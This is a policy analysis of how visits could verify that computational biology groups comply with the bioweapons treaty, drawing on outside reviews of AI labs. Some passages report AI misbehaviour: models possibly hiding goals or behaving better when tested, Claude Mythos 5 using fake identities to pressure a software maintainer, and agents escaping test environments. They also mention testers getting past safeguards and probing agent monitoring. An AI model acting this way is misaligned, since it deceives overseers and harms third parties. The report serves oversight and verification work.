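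These problems are worst when visitors ask general questions. An innocent programmer and a guilty one will give the same answer to "Do you work on weapons?" Visitors learn more by choosing a particular project from the job log and asking several people about it separately, before they can compare answers. They might ask the biologist why the group abandoned its first set of designs, ask the engineer to name the person who requested the second set, and ask the manager to name the person who received the results.

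Interviewers should expect some disagreement between accounts, because even honest people remember conversations differently, as the visitors to Vector did. A discrepancy over a date or a file name means little. It is more serious if two people who worked together for a year name different sponsors, or if neither can say where the designs went.

Technical follow-up questions make invented answers harder to maintain. An engineer who says that a model was searching for stable enzymes can open the code and show where it rewards stability. The visitors can then ask to rerun the job with the same data and settings and check whether the output is roughly the same. Few laboratory experiments allow such a quick check. A match confirms that the records describe a real calculation, although the staff could still be wrong or dishonest about its purpose.

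The visiting team therefore needs people who can follow the answers. The VEREX experts wanted auditors with knowledge of accounting, forensics and research, as well as technical interpreters. For a computational group, the team would also need a machine-learning engineer and a biologist who understands what the designs might do. An interpreter who mistranslates a technical term could create a false contradiction.

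The experts also worried that an employer or government might punish staff for their answers, and they insisted that nobody may force employees into an interview that resembles a trial. A host could promise in writing that staff may discuss the agreed subjects without breaking their confidentiality agreements, and that nobody will lose a job for answering. Interviewees should also be free to remain silent, as the Munich rules allowed in some situations.

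Recording an interview lets both sides check later what was said, but it may make people more cautious. Visitors could instead take written notes and let the interviewee correct them, which is slower but produces an agreed text. Employees speak more candidly in private than with a manager in the room, though an employee who fears the government may not believe the interview is private.

### People who come forward

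Some of the best information may come from people the visitors never choose to interview. Vladimir Pasechnik explained what the Soviet institutes were for, and Stiefel and colleagues credit whistleblowers with a key role in revealing Iraq's programme. An insider can tell visitors that a project exists, the fact that a sample of 400 jobs is most likely to miss.

Stiefel and colleagues propose secure channels for anonymous, encrypted reports, with AI tools to help assess which are credible and urgent. They also want international protection for whistleblowers, because a whistleblower's own government may be breaking the treaty. This is sensible, but an international office could not stop a government from arresting someone in its own country. It could keep a whistleblower's name secret and perhaps help someone who had already left the country.

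Anonymous reports can also be mistaken or malicious. A former employee with a grudge might describe a harmless toxin project as a weapons programme. Visitors should treat a report as a reason to request specific records. If someone names a project, a month and a supplier, visitors can check the job log for that month and ask the supplier about the project's orders without revealing their source.

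### When no employee can explain the work

Interviews depend on people remembering what they did and why. This becomes a problem when AI agents do much of the work. A researcher may ask an agent to find proteins with a certain property, leave it running overnight and receive 50 candidates in the morning. If visitors ask why the agent rejected one design and kept another, the researcher may not know.

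In older projects, a scientist who could not explain her own experiment would have raised suspicion, because she might not have done it or might have been hiding something. When an AI agent has done the work, an innocent researcher may also be unable to explain it, so visitors lose one of their better ways of telling innocent and dishonest researchers apart.

Visitors could ask the AI agent about its work, but it would generate a new answer rather than recall what it did. Unless it can read the original transcript, it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Even with the transcript, it would be interpreting a record that the visitors could read themselves.

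When an AI agent does computational work, visitors should concentrate on the decisions people still make. Someone wrote the instructions, gave the agent access to tools and data, and chose what to do with the results. Visitors can ask that person to state the task from memory, then compare the answer with the instructions in the transcript. They can also ask who approved the designs before they went to a wet lab, and what that person checked.

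A group that expects visitors should save its AI agents' transcripts along with the code and results, and require a named person to approve each DNA order. If it has done neither, its staff may be unable to show that a project was peaceful, even if they answer every question honestly.

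## How outside reviewers examine AI laboratories

AI companies do nearly all their work on computers, and some already let outsiders read internal documents, question staff and run unreleased models. These reviewers mostly ask what a model might do, while BWC visitors would ask what people had done with a model and for whom, which is harder to test. But in both cases the evidence is in files that the host wants to protect, so the companies' arrangements show what a computational biology group could offer visitors.

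### Three weeks with a company's risk report

In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. It shared the report with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the team's conclusions and describes how the team worked.

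A small team of reviewers received Anthropic's unredacted draft report on 11 February, along with the company's proposed redactions. They also read a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing staff. They asked more than two dozen questions in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document, but the review mentions no spoken interviews. They sent Anthropic a first version of their review after two weeks and a second on 4 March, after the company had revised its report.

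The answers eased some of the reviewers' concerns and increased others. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded power-seeking. Staff told the reviewers that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. The reviewers then treated the matter as minor. Staff also admitted that an experiment on hidden sabotage had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made the reviewers slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in other experiments.

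A staff survey caused another disagreement. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noticed in another company document that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after the company followed up. The reviewers thought the follow-up might have pressured these employees. Visitors to a biology group have the same reason to interview staff themselves rather than rely on a manager's summary.

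Anthropic blacked out five passages in the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. The reviewers had read all five and found the redactions reasonable, though they thought the company could have released part of one. They said the hidden information had little influence on their conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew that people outside the company had read the blacked-out passages.

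Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. It published both versions of its review and listed the two significant and six minor objections it had dropped after Anthropic's revisions. The Benelux states published nothing comparable after their reviews.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it could not confirm that the model was incapable of hiding dangerous goals, partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better during it. The reviewers also said they were more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence from outside the review.

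### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked much more closely with the company later in the year, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

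In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

This access let the reviewers compare a public statement with a private one. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup from AI was significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a different impression from the private one. Visitors to a state's biology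 group could similarly compare Form A with the group's internal reports to its ministry.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The public has to take much of this on trust because, METR writes, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

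Bot Mutiny reports that during the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it.

Other reviews in 2026 had different terms. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under the October terms Anthropic could no longer veto publication.

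| METR's review | What the reviewers had | Time | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, February to March | Unredacted report, written answers | Three weeks | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Results from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, the model itself | Ten business days with the model | Could review and edit |
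| Misalignment section, October | One internal report | A "relatively lightweight" review | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Research speed, August to October | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Redaction, used heavily |

The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of how open the host has been, because a host that shows visitors very little has nothing to redact. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review based on one document, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the review with the deepest access.

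### How independent are the reviewers?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

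According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for these assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR recognised it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

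Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot turn its supervisors away. But METR has disagreed with its host in public despite being an invited reviewer that depends on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found something that could stop a product or start a criminal case, which is closer to what BWC visitors would be looking for.

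### Government testers and biological tools

Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 employees, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The News Times reprint puts the institute's government backing at £360 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The American center has agreements with developers that let it test models before and after release, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

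In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published findings six days after the company announced the model. Companies take part in this testing voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

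The testers try to make a model give help that its developer has told it to refuse. They have got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, they could get round the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general method for doing this rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

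These tests show what a determined user could get from a model, but not what any user has asked for. They also suit chatbots better than biological design tools, many of which return sequences without any refusals for testers to bypass. For some of these tools, the main safeguard is that the developers left dangerous sequences out of the training data.

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute examined this safeguard for protein models whose weights anyone can download. It found the safeguard effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable" against further training. Two Johns Hopkins researchers had raised the same doubt about the Evo genome models.

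The institute also tested whether AI coding agents could recreate published biological tools from limited information. If they can, visitors cannot assume that a group lacks a restricted tool just because the tool's developer never supplied it.

Testing carries its own risks. In one of the institute's exercises, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. Visitors who tested a biological design tool too realistically could generate a dangerous design. They and the host would need to agree beforehand on harmless stand-ins, such as a phage protein in place of a toxin.

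### The European Commission can demand access

Companies chose to accept all of these reviews. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models whether or not the developer agrees, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale.

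This is the closest thing in AI to an inspection, because the host does not set the terms. Its scope is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

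The lawyers' argument has a basis in the text of the Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. Companies were running these agents in internal tests. However, the same provision excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer is arguably being tested in those conditions, even if nobody intended it. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that customers already use.

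A computational biology group would have stronger grounds for an exemption than either company. It may never sell anything, and the Act separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. A tool that designs only proteins may not count as general-purpose. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the strongest existing power to examine AI models would probably not cover a defence ministry's biology group.

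### Research on verifying AI agreements

Researchers have also asked how states could check one another's promises about AI. Two papers from the summer of 2025 overlap most with BWC visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers large-scale development and use of AI. It describes three methods that depend on people: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, and calls all three well established in checking compliance with regulations or international agreements.

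One suggestion that would be easy to adopt is to let employees see, in confidence, some of the claims their employer has made to outsiders. Most scientists at a biodefence institute have probably never read Form A of their government's declaration, so they would not know if it were false. Visitors could ask the host to show each employee the entry about their own group, and could then give employees a private way to respond.

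The paper treats interviews as a way to catch what interviewees reveal unintentionally. To protect other secrets, the two sides could agree in advance on a narrow scope for the questions. The paper mentions more reliable lie detection only as a hypothetical improvement. Intelligence work may succeed without the host's cooperation, but states with weak intelligence services would have to rely on states with stronger ones. Most BWC members have been in that position before, because they had no source like Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet bioweapons scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

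*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would interview staff on neutral ground, with guarantees for the staff's safety, and whistleblowers might receive a guarantee of asylum. Asylum would help an employee who feared the government, but it would also give the government a strong reason not to invite anyone, so it fits a binding agreement much better than a voluntary visit.

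In the paper's most ambitious proposal, the host would let an AI model read sensitive data or model weights and release only a final answer that revealed no sensitive information. At a biology group, for example, both sides could agree to ask whether any design file contains an undeclared toxin. They would run the AI examiner on a computer with no outside connection, receive a yes or no, and wipe the computer.

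Anthropic's scan of its training tasks was a simple forerunner of this and shows some of the difficulties. The scan missed 4% of the material, and METR recommended that such reviews use several different AI models, with people checking their judgements. Anthropic also wanted a correct answer, whereas a host with something to hide could leave files out or plant text that misleads the examiner. Visitors would need some way to confirm that they had all the files, as they would with logs.

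Reviewers already use some of these techniques, while others exist only on paper:

| Technique | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reading unredacted reports and asking written questions | METR has done this at Anthropic |
| Interviewing staff at the host's site | METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic |
| Running an unreleased model | METR and government institutes do this |
| Attacking a company's monitoring to see what it misses | METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI |
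| Interviews by international inspectors on neutral ground | Proposed, and possible with existing means |
| Asylum for whistleblowers under an AI agreement | Proposed |
| Repeating part of a training run to check a claim about a model | Proposed as a check on states |
| An AI examiner that reads secrets and releases only a verdict | Proposed; companies scan their own files with AI |
| Reliable lie detection | Does not exist |

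The OpenAI exercise is the one visitors to a biology group would be least likely to think of. According to Bot Mutiny, the reviewers found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. Visitors could try a much simpler test by asking a programmer to run a harmless job in an unusual way, then checking whether it appears in the log.

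### When the host is a government

One obstacle to copying these reviews is the time they take. METR spent about 27 working weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) on one question at one company. The 12 experts who toured the Munich institute had two days each, less than five working weeks in total, to cover everything from air filters to export control. Having fewer rooms to tour is not a reason to make visits to computational groups shorter.

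Secrecy is a harder problem for BWC visits. Anthropic wanted to protect its methods from competitors, and METR is not a competitor. METR also has safeguards. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with details of unreleased models limited to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. A defence ministry wants to keep its secrets from other governments, and BWC visitors usually work for those governments. These officials cannot credibly promise to withhold findings from the ministry that paid for their trip, and that ministry would have little use for a visitor who did.

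The two sides could appoint a small panel of reviewers who work for neither. The panel would read the classified files and report only on points agreed beforehand, much as IBBIS controls access to Microsoft's toxin data. Some states' secrecy laws would not allow even this. Where the laws did allow it, other governments, like METR's readers, would know what the reviewers concluded but not why.

Military scientists are also less free to talk than Anthropic's employees. A company can write a letter releasing its staff from a confidentiality agreement. A scientist who discusses classified work with a foreigner may commit a crime, so the host would have to formally authorise the topics of each interview. Even an innocent scientist might then refuse any question outside those topics.

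Some of METR's practices would place very little burden on a ministry. Visitors could publish a list of what they asked for and did not get, including any check the host cancelled halfway through. If at least one visitor had been allowed to read the missing material, they could say whether it would have affected their conclusions. They could also publish their first draft with the final one, so that other states could see which criticisms were removed after the host commented.

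Outsiders can sometimes test models without an invitation. METR's list includes tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement", which was possible because anyone can download those models. Other states could likewise test any biological design tool that a government group had published and use the results to prepare their questions, but they would learn nothing about the group's unpublished tools.

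## A trial visit to a computational group, worked through

The visit below is a thought experiment. No state has hosted one of this kind, and the group, its host country and all the probabilities are invented.

The group designs proteins for a government. Its 15 staff are a director, six biologists who program, four machine-learning engineers, two people who look after data and accounts, a project manager and an administrator. It has 64 GPUs in the basement, a cloud account for busy months and a contract with a private wet lab an hour's drive away. Its published work is on proteins that bind to bacterial toxins and neutralise them, which doctors might one day use as antidotes. Staff need detailed models of a toxin to design an antidote, so the group has many of the files that a weapons project would have.

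A team makes the same three-day visit to three versions of this group:

- **The open group** does only civilian work, and the science ministry pays for all of it.
- **The secretive group** does the same civilian work, but three employees spend every Thursday on a classified project for the defence ministry. They design proteins for sensors that detect toxins, using eight extra GPUs in a locked cabinet. The work is lawful. The ministry keeps it secret because the results would tell an enemy which toxins the army cannot yet detect.
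- **The violating group** also lends three employees to the defence ministry on Thursdays. They design toxins for a weapon on a separate system in a ministry building across town, and a military laboratory makes the most promising ones.

### Would the forms lead anyone to this group?

Organisers looking for a site would probably start with the host's confidence-building forms. None of the three groups has a containment laboratory, so only the part of Form A on biodefence could apply. The United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) requires a government to list any facility, state-owned or not, that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the national biodefence programme. The form does not give a percentage.

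The open group has no defence money, so it would not appear on the form. At the secretive group, three people working one day in five make up 4% of staff time, and the cabinet holds 11% of the GPUs. An official could reasonably decide that neither figure is substantial. The contract would then appear only in a summary of what all the programme's contractors do. If the official did list the group, the rules for shared facilities require details only of the biodefence portion. The entry would show three people and no laboratory floor area, and it would leave out the computers, models and data because the form has no field for them.

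The violating group's government would not declare a weapons project, and the rest of the group's work is civilian. Visitors who relied on the forms would therefore find either none of the three groups or only the secretive one, which has done nothing wrong.

Organisers could instead search scientific papers and patents, which Stiefel and colleagues recommend for seeing who is working on what, and with whom. Suppose a search finds 40 protein-design groups in the host country. It would miss any group that never publishes, and somebody would still have to choose one of the 40. If the host government chose, a guilty one would pick an innocent group. The host might take a choice by the visitors as an accusation.

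Drawing lots avoids both problems. Stiefel and colleagues want states to agree on criteria for which laboratories qualify for routine inspections and when they happen, partly because a defensible schedule makes it harder to claim political bias. The same argument applies to voluntary visits.

Better forms would also help. Governments could use them to name the groups they fund to design biological molecules on computers, state how much computing power each group has, and list the laboratories that make the designed molecules. Stiefel and colleagues recommend updating the forms to reflect the use of AI in biology, though they do not suggest these questions.

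There may soon be an occasion to add them. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, states would start a review of the forms at the Tenth Review Conference and repeat it once in every five-year cycle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) dates that conference to 2027. The proposal could still change, since the draft had reached its seventh revision by 27 August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

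Any government could add a paragraph about a computational group to its declaration without waiting for new forms. In its 2016 declaration, Germany similarly volunteered information about the Munich institute that the form did not require, including details of a biodefence conference the institute hosts every other year, as Lentzos notes.

### Six visitors and six questions

Suppose the lot falls on the 15-person group. The visiting team has six members:

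- two biologists, one of them a specialist in toxins
- a machine-learning engineer
- a forensic examiner, who can often tell whether somebody has altered or deleted files
- an auditor, who reads contracts and bills
- a leader who has been on treaty visits before

The visitors come from six countries in several regions, and at least one of those countries is not an ally of the host. Many delegations to the treaty's meetings have few staff, as NTI points out, so the organisers may have to recruit the engineer and the examiner from universities.

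Three days is the usual length of the on-site part of a peer review exercise, according to Espona, but the preparation takes much longer. The Benelux exercise lasted six months in all, and the Kyrgyz one lasted ten. In the trial, the team writes to the host eight weeks ahead. It asks the group to switch off any automatic deletion of logs from that day, and to answer six questions in writing:

1. Who paid for each project in the past two years, and who received the results?
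2. Which computers and cloud accounts have staff used for their work, including any outside the building?
3. Which models does the group have, and has anyone trained them further?
4. Which designs has a laboratory made, and which laboratory was it?
5. Do any employees also work for another organisation?
6. Which subjects will staff refuse to discuss, and what can the host offer instead?

The open group answers every question. The secretive group discloses that three employees use eight further GPUs for classified defence work on detection, but says they will not discuss it. The violating group leaves the ministry's system out of its second answer and writes in its fifth that three employees teach at a university on Thursdays.

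Sending the questions eight weeks ahead gives a guilty host time to prepare. But it also makes the host commit to one account before it knows what the visitors will ask next. A false written answer stays on file, so a defector or a journalist could expose it years later.

### Three days on site

The team arrives on a Tuesday. The director speaks for an hour, and the tour of the corridor and machine room is shorter. The engineer counts the GPUs and compares their serial numbers with the purchase records. The forensic examiner watches an employee export the job log, then calculates its hash so that either side can later show whether anyone has changed the copy. Meanwhile, the auditor reads contracts, cloud bills and DNA orders from the group's own files.

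On Wednesday, the host presents three projects of its choice. The biologists and the engineer read the code for each one and ask staff to repeat a run. In the afternoon, the visitors split into pairs and interview six employees separately about the same projects.

Thursday morning is for anything that did not fit earlier. The team then drafts its report alone. The host may point out factual errors, attach its own comments and ask the team to remove secrets, but it cannot change the findings.

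The code and model weights never leave the host's machines. An employee sits at the keyboard, and the visitors say which file to open. Visitors to Munich could attach an index of the hosts' photographs to their summary, as Lentzos describes. The trial team attaches a similar index of screenshots, with a hash of each one. In a later dispute, the host can produce the original image, and a neutral expert can confirm that it matches the hash.

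Visitors can check a published model's weights by comparing hashes. For a private model, they agree with the host on a set of harmless proteins, ask an employee to run the model on those proteins, and look at the scores.

Unpublished sequences are harder to handle, because they may be worth a great deal to a company or a rival laboratory. Both sides could agree to use a program that compares every design with a list of known toxins and displays only the number of matches. This would be a simpler version of the AI examiner proposed for AI agreements. The host could also mask the letters on the screen, but then the biologists could not tell what the protein was.

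This works less well at a group that makes antidotes. Its files describe many toxins for good reasons, so staff would have to explain many of the matches. The program could also miss a new toxin that resembled nothing on the list.

### The same visit to three groups

At the open group, the visitors find untidy records. The log has a two-week gap in March, when a disk failed. A doctoral student ran some jobs on a laptop, and three DNA orders do not match any design file because somebody renamed the files. Staff can explain the student's jobs and the orders by Thursday, but they have only an email about the disk failure. Some innocent groups would have worse gaps and fail the visit.

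At the secretive group, the visitors also find a locked cabinet. The host shows them the cover page of the contract and brings in an official, who says that the project is about detection. The host also lets them read the cabinet's electricity meter. Stiefel and colleagues suggest using energy records to see when a biological laboratory is busy, which also works for computers. The readings show that the cabinet is busy on Thursdays and almost idle otherwise. This fits the host's account of the hours, but a weapons project could produce the same readings.

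At the violating group, the job log is genuine and nearly complete. Staff had no need to falsify it because they do the weapons work elsewhere. The only clue is in the door records, which show three employees out every Thursday except in the week of the visit. When the auditor asks why, all three say they teach and that the university gave them the week off.

If the auditor presses further, the host has a second story ready. It can apologise and say that the three do classified defence work, which it was not free to mention. The violating group, which had looked like the open group, would then look like the secretive group.

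| What the team checks | Open group | Secretive group | Violating group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine room | 64 GPUs | 64 GPUs and a locked cabinet that the host disclosed | 64 GPUs |
| Job log | Complete apart from ordinary gaps | Complete for the main system, none for the cabinet | Complete apart from ordinary gaps |
| Contracts | All civilian | One mostly blacked out | All civilian |
| Three employees' Thursdays | At their desks | Classified work | "Teaching" |
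| Interviews | Accounts agree | Accounts agree, with some refusals | Accounts agree |
| DNA orders | Match the design files, except for three that staff explain | Match the design files | Match, because the military laboratory makes the hidden designs |

The secretive group and a violating group that has changed its story differ mainly in when they made the disclosure. A more careful violator would remove even that difference by disclosing a fake detection project in its written answers. The visitors could then tell the two groups apart only by learning what the classified files contained or where the designs went. A small panel that both sides trusted might be able to read the files, but a guilty host would refuse, and so would many innocent defence ministries.

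The violating group therefore gets a cleaner result than the secretive one. A government that punished hosts for every refusal would encourage innocent hosts to hide their defence work, making them even harder to tell apart from violators.

### Wording the final report

The visitors to Tbilisi limited their main finding to what they had observed. A report on a computational group should also state what part of the group's computing the team examined, and who chose it. For the secretive group, the central paragraph might read:

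> The team counted 64 GPUs, read the log of jobs run on them and examined three projects that the host had chosen. It observed nothing in this work inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The team did not examine a separate system of eight GPUs, which the host said was used for classified defence work, so it has no basis for judging that system.

For the other two groups, the last two sentences would be different:

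The host stated in writing that staff had used no other computers for their work. The team did not check this statement against records from outside the group.

This wording is true of both the open group and the violating group, and other governments can see from it exactly which claim they are taking on trust. If the team had offered reassurance about the group's activities in general, as the visitors to Munich did about the institute's, it would have vouched for a system it did not know existed.

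The team should attach its questions, the host's answers, every refusal and the reason given for it, and the index of screenshots. Another team could then start from the unresolved points instead of repeating the tour.

### How far should a clean visit lower suspicion?

A visit is clean if the team finds nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. A clean result is less reassuring the more often violators would also pass, and it would be no evidence of compliance if they all passed.

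Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. In words, the chance that a group which passed is a violator equals the share of all groups that are violators and pass, divided by the share of all groups that pass. If V means that the group is a violator and C means that the visit was clean, the rule is:

P(V | C) = P(C | V) × P(V) ÷ [P(C | V) × P(V) + P(C | not V) × P(not V)]

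The vertical bar means "given", so P(V | C) is the probability of a violation given a clean visit. P(V), the prior, is the probability assigned to a violation before the visit.

Suppose a government starts with a suspicion of 5%. It believes that 95% of compliant groups would pass the visit, and that 80% of violators would. The result is:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.9425, or about 4.2%

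The same calculation can be done with a count of 10,000 groups. Of the 500 violators, 400 pass the visit, as do 9,025 of the 9,500 compliant groups. Violators are therefore 400 of the 9,425 groups that pass, or about 4.2%, compared with 5% of all groups before the visit.

A visit that only 40% of violators could pass would do better. Then 200 violators would pass along with the 9,025 compliant groups, and the probability that a group that passed is a violator would fall to about 2.2%.

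The table adds a hostile government that starts at 60%, and shows what each government should think if the group fails. In every row, 95% of compliant groups would pass.

| Suspicion before the visit | Violators that would pass | After a clean visit | After a failed visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 60% | 80% | 56% | 86% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 95% |

The hostile government has good reason to remain suspicious after a clean but weak visit, so its suspicion doesn't necessarily show bad faith. A failed visit changes opinions much more than a clean one. But in the first row, more than four in five of the groups that fail are innocent, so a failure should lead to more questions before anyone makes an accusation.

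By Bayes' rule, finding a classified system counts against a group only if violators are more likely than compliant groups to have one. If a quarter of each have one, finding it should not change the level of suspicion. Nobody has data on whether violators are more likely to have one.

These figures are about one group, but governments mostly want to know about the whole state, and for that the choice of site can matter more than anything the visitors do once they arrive. Suppose a guilty state has 40 groups, one of which is in violation, and visitors would always catch the violator if they went there. If they choose one group at random, they have a 2.5% chance of visiting the violator. Each of the other groups would pass 95% of the time, like any compliant group. About 93% of guilty states would therefore get a clean result, against 95% of innocent ones, so a clean visit would lower the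 estimated probability that the state is guilty from 5% to about 4.9%.

All these pass rates are guesses, but organisers could measure them by running a test with several friendly groups. Some groups would hide a harmless project, such as a redesigned jellyfish protein that stands in for a toxin, and others would hide nothing. The organisers would not tell the visitors which groups were hiding something. The pilot visits that Stiefel and colleagues propose would be a good opportunity to run this test.

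A small test would give only a rough answer. If the visitors found the hidden project in six of the ten groups that had one, the best estimate would be that 40% of violators pass, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. Friendly groups would probably also hide things less well than a government with years to prepare.

### Six changes to the visit

The basic visit has obvious weaknesses, since the host chose the projects and every record came from the group's own files. The table starts from that visit, which 80% of violators and 95% of compliant groups would pass, and shows what might happen if organisers changed one thing at a time. The percentages are guesses about a mixture of violators, some more careful than the imaginary group and some less, and the costs are also estimates.

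| Change | Violators that pass | Compliant groups that pass | Suspicion after a clean visit | Extra cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 4.2% | None | None |
| Random choice of rooms and log entries | 75% | 95% | 4.0% | Two working days | The draw may land on commercial or military secrets |
| Records from third parties | 60% | 93% | 3.3% | Five working days, after weeks of getting consent | Suppliers promised their customers privacy |
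| Visit to the contract laboratory | 65% | 95% | 3.5% | Three working days, plus any testing | The laboratory has other clients to protect |
| Second visit within a year | 76% | 93% | 4.1% | Nearly double | It treats an innocent host as a suspect |
| Reciprocity | 80% | 95% | 4.2% | A full visit in every participating country | Countries with more such groups have more to reveal |
| Standard template | 78% | 97% | 4.1% | Months of negotiation, then little | Violators would know what to prepare for |

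**Random choice.** On the first morning, the team could roll dice in front of the host to pick rooms and log entries, which would leave the host no time to coach anyone about them. This would catch careless violators who used the main system. It would not help at the violating group, because no entry in its log belongs to the weapons project. To meet the objection about secrets, the host could reject a few draws, as long as the report includes the number rejected.

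**Third-party records** help most because a guilty host does not control them. At the violating group, the auditor could check the university's timetable and find that none of the three employees teaches there. The government might order a state university to lie, but it would have trouble changing old course lists and students' memories. Records from cloud and DNA suppliers would help less here, since the defence ministry bought the hidden computers and a military laboratory made the designs.

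More groups that have done nothing wrong would fail this check, because two organisations' records rarely agree on every date and amount. The team should therefore give staff time to explain differences before it records a failure.

At the contract laboratory, the visitors could test physical samples, which they could not do at the group's offices. Stiefel and colleagues explain that PCR, the common method of copying DNA, can quickly detect a sequence that the tester has specified beforehand. Visitors could use it to confirm that a declared design is in the freezer. To look for undeclared designs, they would need metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without a specified target. They could use mass spectrometry to identify the proteins that the laboratory had produced.

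Metagenomic sequencing would also read other clients' material. The two sides could send the samples to an independent laboratory. After each client had removed its own sequences, the laboratory would report only those missing from the group's declared list. The two sides would have to find that laboratory themselves, because the treaty has no network of reference laboratories, though Stiefel and colleagues propose one. The contract laboratory might also be in another country, whose government would have to agree. And a clean result would mean little if the violators had used a different laboratory, as they do in this example.

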